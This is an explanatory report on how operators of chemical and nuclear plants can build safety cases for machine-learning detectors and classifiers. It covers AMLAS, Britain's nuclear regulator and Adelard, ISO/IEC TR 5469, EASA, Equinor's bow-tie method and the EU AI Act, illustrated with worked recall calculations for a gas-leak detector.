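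The University of York has developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. AMLAS has six stages, and each produces part of the argument. John McDermid, who directed the university's programme on autonomous systems, described its work on safety cases at the Hazards Forum meeting and said that this work was increasingly influencing industry, standards and regulation.

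Suppose the ethylene oxide plant wants to test its shutdown valves every two years instead of every year. At the end of the first year, the classifier scores each valve, and technicians test only the valves it flags. They still fully test every valve at the end of the second year. The classifier now performs a credited function, meaning the safety case depends on it working.

| AMLAS stage | What the plant has to show | Possible evidence |
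|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector decides only which valves can skip the first test | Hazard analysis and a list of the valves covered |
| Safety requirements | Recall is high enough for that use | A calculation of how often valves would be out of action |
| Data | The records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Inspection results for each type of valve |
| Model learning | The developers had good reasons for their choices | Records of each version and checks for leakage |
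| Verification | The detector meets the requirements on data its developers did not use | Later years, other sites and deliberate faults |
| Deployment | It still meets them when connected to the plant | A silent trial, run-time checks and a fallback procedure |

The second stage determines how much testing the plant needs. A valve that fails in the first year and escapes the detector stays out of action for the whole of the second year. If valves fail at a rate of λ per year and the detector's recall is *r*, the average share of valves out of action is roughly:

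unavailability ≈ (λ / 2) × (2 − *r*)

With one failure per 50 valve-years, unavailability is 1% for a perfect detector and 2% for one that catches nothing. If the plant can accept 1.5%, recall must be at least 50%. The classifier caught 15 of 20 failing valves, so the 95% lower bound on its recall is about 54%. The evidence is therefore just enough for this use, even though the classifier falls far short of SIL 1.

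This conclusion depends on the 20 valves being representative. If 18 of them were the same model, the plant has almost no evidence about other models and should keep testing those yearly. It also needs to test a random sample of the unflagged valves each year, or it could take up to two years to notice a fall in recall. The safety case should state in advance what result would end the arrangement, to avoid a dispute after the first bad year.

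Like a test, a safety case can reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who wrote it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A plant can reduce this risk by paying an independent engineer to look for reasons not to use the detector, and giving that engineer access to the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

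## What do regulators and standards require before a safety decision rests on one?

The amount of evidence a regulator expects depends on how the operator uses the detector's output. Suppose the ethylene oxide plant fits 400 valves with microphones that pick up ultrasound from escaping gas, and a detector turns the sound into a leak score for each valve. Technicians also check every valve with a handheld gas meter every three months. The table shows five roles the plant could give the detector.

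| Role | What the plant does with the scores | If the detector misses a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Background analysis | Engineers compare makes of valve before ordering new ones | The next quarterly check finds it |
| Advice | Technicians visit high-scoring valves between checks | The next quarterly check finds it |
| Grounds for fewer inspections | Valves with low scores get one check a year | Gas may escape for up to a year |
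| Credited function | The detector replaces some conventional gas alarms, and the safety case assigns it a failure probability | Staff may get no warning |
| Automatic action | A high score shuts off the gas supply | Gas keeps flowing unless another barrier stops it |

Adelard's report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ranks AI by autonomy. At the lowest level, software only provides information. At higher levels, it gives advice that takes effect only if a person accepts it, controls something simple within limits, or plans whole sequences of actions. Adelard counts predictive maintenance as advice. The leak detector therefore still counts as advice after the plant cuts the checks from four a year to one, because a planner approves the schedule. But with fewer checks to catch what the detector misses, safety depends on the detector much more than before.

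A scale of autonomy alone would not show this change. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) uses two scales, one for autonomy and one for the safety significance of a failure. It describes a seven-month trial in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through possible uses of AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts AI into four levels by how close it is to a safety function. Level A covers AI inside a safety system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing one. Level C covers AI that can affect the safety function indirectly. At level D, engineers have separated the AI well enough that it can't affect the safety function. The document also divides AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II requires additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate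 methods for class III. The three-weight valve classifier might belong in class I, but a large network would not.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, which is due to include requirements.

### Background analysis and advice

Even background analysis can affect safety through the people who read it. Adelard wants operators to know what a system may leave out as well as what it may get wrong, because omissions are harder to notice. If the plant's microphones work badly on one make of valve, that make will seem to leak less, and the plant may order more of it. The results of the quarterly checks are the backup source of information.

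Advice needs more support than a statement of fact, because a technician can look up a fact elsewhere but can't easily check the reasons behind a recommendation. Adelard expects the operator to show that users have the time, knowledge and training to reject bad advice. It also warns against making a person a "liability sink", blamed for errors that nobody could reasonably have spotted.

One use in ONR's trial shows how modest the performance target can be at this level. Nuclear sites store radioactive sludge in skips, and how full a skip can be depends on how runny the sludge is. A camera would film drops of sludge, and software would estimate the runniness from how they change shape. The preliminary target is to get at least two out of every three drops right. Qualified staff would make the final decision, and such a low target would be hard to defend without them.

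The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team. EASA expects developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and keep the test data independent. The paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications based on it.

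### Fewer inspections

Another use in the ONR trial closely resembles the leak detector. Radiographers examine images of welds for defects that could let radioactive material leak. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are considering software that would screen the images first. A radiographer would still review every image with a serious defect, but only a sample of those the software had cleared.

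The target is a 90% probability of detecting serious defects, shown with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. With the formula for a clean record:

0.9ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 28.4

The software would have to find 29 defects out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if it missed one. Nuclear welds have few defects, so even this many may be hard to collect. ONR says developers should consider at the outset whether data from other applications or artificial data would be suitable. The developers trained and tested the software only on images with defects, so their tests provide little evidence of how many sound welds it would flag, which will determine how much work it saves.

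ONR also looked at software for sorting radioactive waste. The existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category, while the software detects about 80% of its target items. A conventional gamma detector would check the radioactivity of the items the software identifies. This is a good backup against wrong identifications, but as ONR describes it, the detector would not check items the software missed. Operators need to make sure a backup covers the relevant kind of error before they rely on it.

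ONR advises operators to begin with strict controls while the software's reliability is uncertain, and to relax them if experience shows they are unnecessary. This only works if the plant keeps collecting evidence about missed items, which is why the radiographer's sample matters.

Adelard would judge the data by their relevance to the intended use, their integrity, and whether there are enough to cover the conditions the detector will meet. The data should include accidents and failures of other equipment, such as a broken sensor. Developers may include extra examples of leaks in the training data so that the model learns to recognise every type. As with reweighting, this raises the scores, so engineers should choose the threshold using data with a realistic share of leaks.

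Even with good data, tests can't show how the model will treat every untested case. Adelard and EPRI also warn against relying on a model's own confidence values. These limits don't rule out fewer inspections, but they are good reasons to keep some.

### Credited functions

A detector that justifies fewer inspections already performs a credited function, but the demands rise sharply if it replaces a conventional barrier. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. The operator therefore has to justify the whole system around it, using one or more of these arguments:

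- The AI can fail without causing a hazard.
- Other equipment or people will catch the failure in time.
- The AI prevents more serious risks than it creates.

British nuclear operators must also make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so they have to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative. Showing that every possible output is safe isn't enough, because a random number generator could pass that test, as Adelard points out. If ordinary gas alarms find leaks just as well, the operator will struggle to justify replacing them.

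Britain's nuclear sector expects computer-based safety systems to have evidence of good development practice and an independent assessment of the finished product. Both are difficult for AI because there is little settled good practice to follow, and an assessor often can't do much more than test the model from outside. Adelard suggests adding monitors for unusual inputs, unsafe outputs and signs of uncertainty inside the model, but it warns against relying heavily on monitors to recognise unfamiliar data.

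ONR commissioned Adelard's report as research, and it isn't regulatory policy. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes a programme of work for the regulator, so much of the detail is still to come. ONR's own report, published a month after Adelard's, is a little more optimistic, citing signs that a suitable system design may allow operators to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. It isn't a formal regulatory position either.

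Other engineers agree that the usual arguments need changing. Lenton's *Safe use of AI on the edge* introduces guidance by the Institution of Engineering and Technology and Britain's defence laboratory. The guidance sets out ten "pillars of assurance" for senior managers, but it is not a set of rules.

### Norway's approach to major accidents

Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, has said less about AI than Britain's nuclear regulator. In *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* (2024), which announced its main theme for 2025, Havtil says that AI can reduce or increase risk, that companies have to consider people, technology and organisation together, and that management is ultimately responsible. The announcement sets no test for data, accuracy or explanation. But the existing rules on safety barriers still apply, and they require companies to establish and maintain barriers as a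 whole.

Ringstad and colleagues at Equinor build on those rules. They argue that existing AI risk assessments tend to overlook major accidents. Some test a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions without considering how a particular plant will use it. Others are so detailed that companies would struggle to comply. A risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, for example, produces a matrix with hundreds of entries. They also think the EU AI Act treats risk mainly as a threat to human and social values, which doesn't match how an industry worried about explosions understands risk.

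Their alternative is to add AI to the bow-tie diagrams that companies already use, whether the AI acts as a barrier, monitors one or helps an operator with a safety-critical task. For the leak detector, engineers would start with a scenario such as an ignited gas cloud and list what else could prevent it. They might find that the microphones and the conventional gas alarms share a power supply, which no test of the model's accuracy would reveal.

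The argument is convincing, because recall that is ample at one plant can be dangerously low at another. But the paper describes only the foundations of a method. It doesn't specify how much recall is enough or what data a company must have, and the team acknowledges that practical tools still need work. Equinor's approach is therefore better for finding the right scenario, while Adelard's is more specific about data and testing.

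### Automatic action

The leak detector could also shut off the gas supply by itself. Adelard would probably treat this as limited control, since the detector can take only one action. Such limits make it easier to list what could go wrong, which here would mainly be a missed leak or an unnecessary shutdown. Adelard warns that unnecessary shutdowns may cancel out the benefit of earlier detection. At the ethylene oxide plant, each one would also lead to a restart, when the reactor is harder to monitor.

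Adelard advises the nuclear industry to develop its assurance methods on systems up to this level before attempting full autonomy. For now, it expects fully autonomous AI to be suitable only where failure would not affect safety or where something outside the AI limits what it can do, such as an enclosure around a robot.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any safety component whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. A model that keeps learning in service is clearly self-evolving. A frozen model is harder to classify, because machine learning produced its behaviour but that behaviour no longer changes. A supplier who sells the leak detector as a safety component for a compressor should settle the classification before designing the product.

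### The EU AI Act and its delay

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in critical infrastructure, which the Act limits to road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list. A company could therefore have more duties under the Act for a leak detector on a town's gas network than for the same detector beside an ethylene oxide reactor. The plant's detector could still count as high-risk if it were a safety component of a product covered by certain other EU laws.

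Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These demands are sensible, but what counts as "sufficiently" representative depends mostly on standards and the supplier's own judgement.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to the *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick, the duties for critical infrastructure and other listed uses start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A listed system already on the market by the December date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies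 it afterwards. A gas company could therefore install a detector before that date and avoid the duties for years, but if retraining counts as a substantial modification, retraining the detector would end the exemption.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience. Orrick notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. The new article applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. If a company uses a leak detector to justify fewer inspections, a missed leak could injure someone, so the supplier would find it hard to defend describing the detector as only a tool for planning maintenance more efficiently.

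The EU is regulating AI in machinery and aviation through the existing laws for those sectors. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, machinery manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) directs the European Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes certain rules about AI safety components.

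### Is an explanation compulsory?

None of these texts bans opaque models outright or treats good test results as sufficient in every role. They differ on what people should understand.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Position on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adelard's report | Research for ONR, March 2026 | Useful only if correct and understandable |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance, with a successor planned | One of several properties to consider |
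| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties delayed | Users must be able to interpret the output |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Some safety software must record data about its decisions |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance, with formal specifications proposed | Explanations should suit the user, with extra safeguards if the model stays partly opaque |

Adelard is the most sceptical about current methods, saying that today's AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced an output, although simpler models such as decision trees are easier to follow. British regulators would rule out most neural networks if they insisted on such an explanation. ONR (2024) instead applies the government's principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability", and Adelard recommends research to define what explainability should mean in nuclear operations.

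The AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but this right excludes critical infrastructure. The Act also requires that users can interpret a system's output, which is a weaker requirement. A technician could interpret a leak score by knowing what it means and when it is unreliable, without knowing how the network calculated it.

EASA's approach is the most practical for an opaque model. EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "black box" far enough and expects them to address the remaining uncertainty in other ways, such as limiting what the system can do. This fits the evidence on attributions, which can be faithful without helping people notice a mistake. A technician who gets a leak alarm mainly needs to know which valve to check, and can then use a gas meter to confirm whether it is leaking.

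### The leak detector, from advice to yearly checks

At the ethylene oxide plant, the leak detector is only advisory at first. Technicians keep checking all 400 valves every three months, whatever the detector's scores, and record every leak. A leak the detector misses is no more dangerous than before, provided the technicians don't become less careful. The quarterly checks also show which leaks the detector missed, which gives the plant the evidence it needs for the next step.

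The plant then wants to check each valve once a year unless the detector flags it. If leaks start at random times, a leak lasts for half the interval between checks on average, which is 1.5 months with quarterly checks and 6 months with yearly ones. Suppose the detector finds a share *r* of leaks straight away and technicians repair them at once. The average duration is then 6(1 − *r*) months. To do at least as well as the quarterly checks, the detector needs:

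6(1 − *r*) ≤ 1.5, so *r* ≥ 75%

More generally, the minimum recall is 1 − (old interval / new interval). If 20 leaks occurred during the advisory year, a detector with a true recall of 75% would have a 2.4% chance of missing no more than one and a 9.1% chance of missing no more than two. Finding 19 of the 20 would therefore show with 95% confidence that recall is above 75%, but finding 18 would not.

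Checks every six months would require a recall of only 50%, and finding 15 of 20 leaks would be enough to support that. The plant could switch to six-monthly checks first and move to yearly checks after collecting more evidence, in line with ONR's advice to relax controls gradually. The next table shows how the other demands change.

| | Advice, with quarterly checks | Yearly checks |
|---|---|---|
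| Data | Recordings from each type of valve | Enough real leaks of each type, including during restarts |
| Testing | Basic accuracy and a manageable number of alarms | Recall above 75% with 95% confidence |
| People | Technicians who know the detector's limits | A named engineer who can restore the old interval |
| Conventional backup | Quarterly checks and gas alarms | Yearly checks and gas alarms |
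| If a microphone fails | Continue as normal | Return that valve to quarterly checks |

The calculation treats all leaks as equally serious. If the one missed leak was by far the largest, the plant should not extend the interval, even though detecting 19 out of 20 leaks passes the test. Engineers following the Equinor approach would notice this because they start with the accident scenario.

As with the shutdown valves, the plant should keep a random sample of valves on the old schedule after the change. But a sample of a quarter of the valves would have only about five leaks a year, so a moderate fall in recall could take several years to notice.

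### What compliance costs

Industry mainly complains that it must satisfy several sets of rules at once. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, by the British research institute BISI, describes a "double regulation problem" for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. It cites a European Investment Bank report in which 62% of EU firms named fragmented regulation and difficult compliance as barriers to investment and exports. That figure covers regulation in general, so it doesn't show what the AI Act costs. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) similarly criticised overlapping nuclear regulators for causing delay and expense, but it didn't single out AI.

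Governments have accepted much of this criticism. The EU removed the separate AI assessment for machinery, and Orrick reports that the Commission must now ask for technical standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the British government wants to remove "duplicative or gold-plated" processes and have its measures in place by December 2027.

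The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine manufacturers that, despite the delay, they still have to assess risks against current technical standards until the new ones appear.

ONR responds to concerns about cost by arguing that British law mostly sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them, which makes it easier to adopt new technology than under detailed rules. The trial found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. The weld software could save about £20 million on a typical new power station, and the waste-sorting technology could save more than £400 million across Britain's nuclear clean-up sites. These are early estimates for technology not yet in routine use, and they don't show what the assurance work would cost. ONR also acknowledges that trials like this one take a lot of effort and need dedicated funding.

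ONR says an operator that buys a detector remains legally accountable for it and needs enough expertise to judge what the supplier provides. Suppliers may be reluctant to share training data or test results because they want to protect their intellectual property, so a smaller company could have to pay for tests the supplier has already done.

Retraining could be the largest recurring burden. Adelard thinks any change to the training data or method will probably require complete revalidation, because nobody can predict its effects. ONR says not every change to a system or its data needs this and recommends a proportionate assessment of each change. The difference matters at the ethylene oxide plant, which needed a year to collect 20 leaks. A leak detector retrained every year, like the valve classifier retrained every month, would not build up a long enough record on new leaks to qualify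 for yearly checks. Stored recordings would not make up for this if they lacked the new valves or the changed conditions that prompted the retraining.
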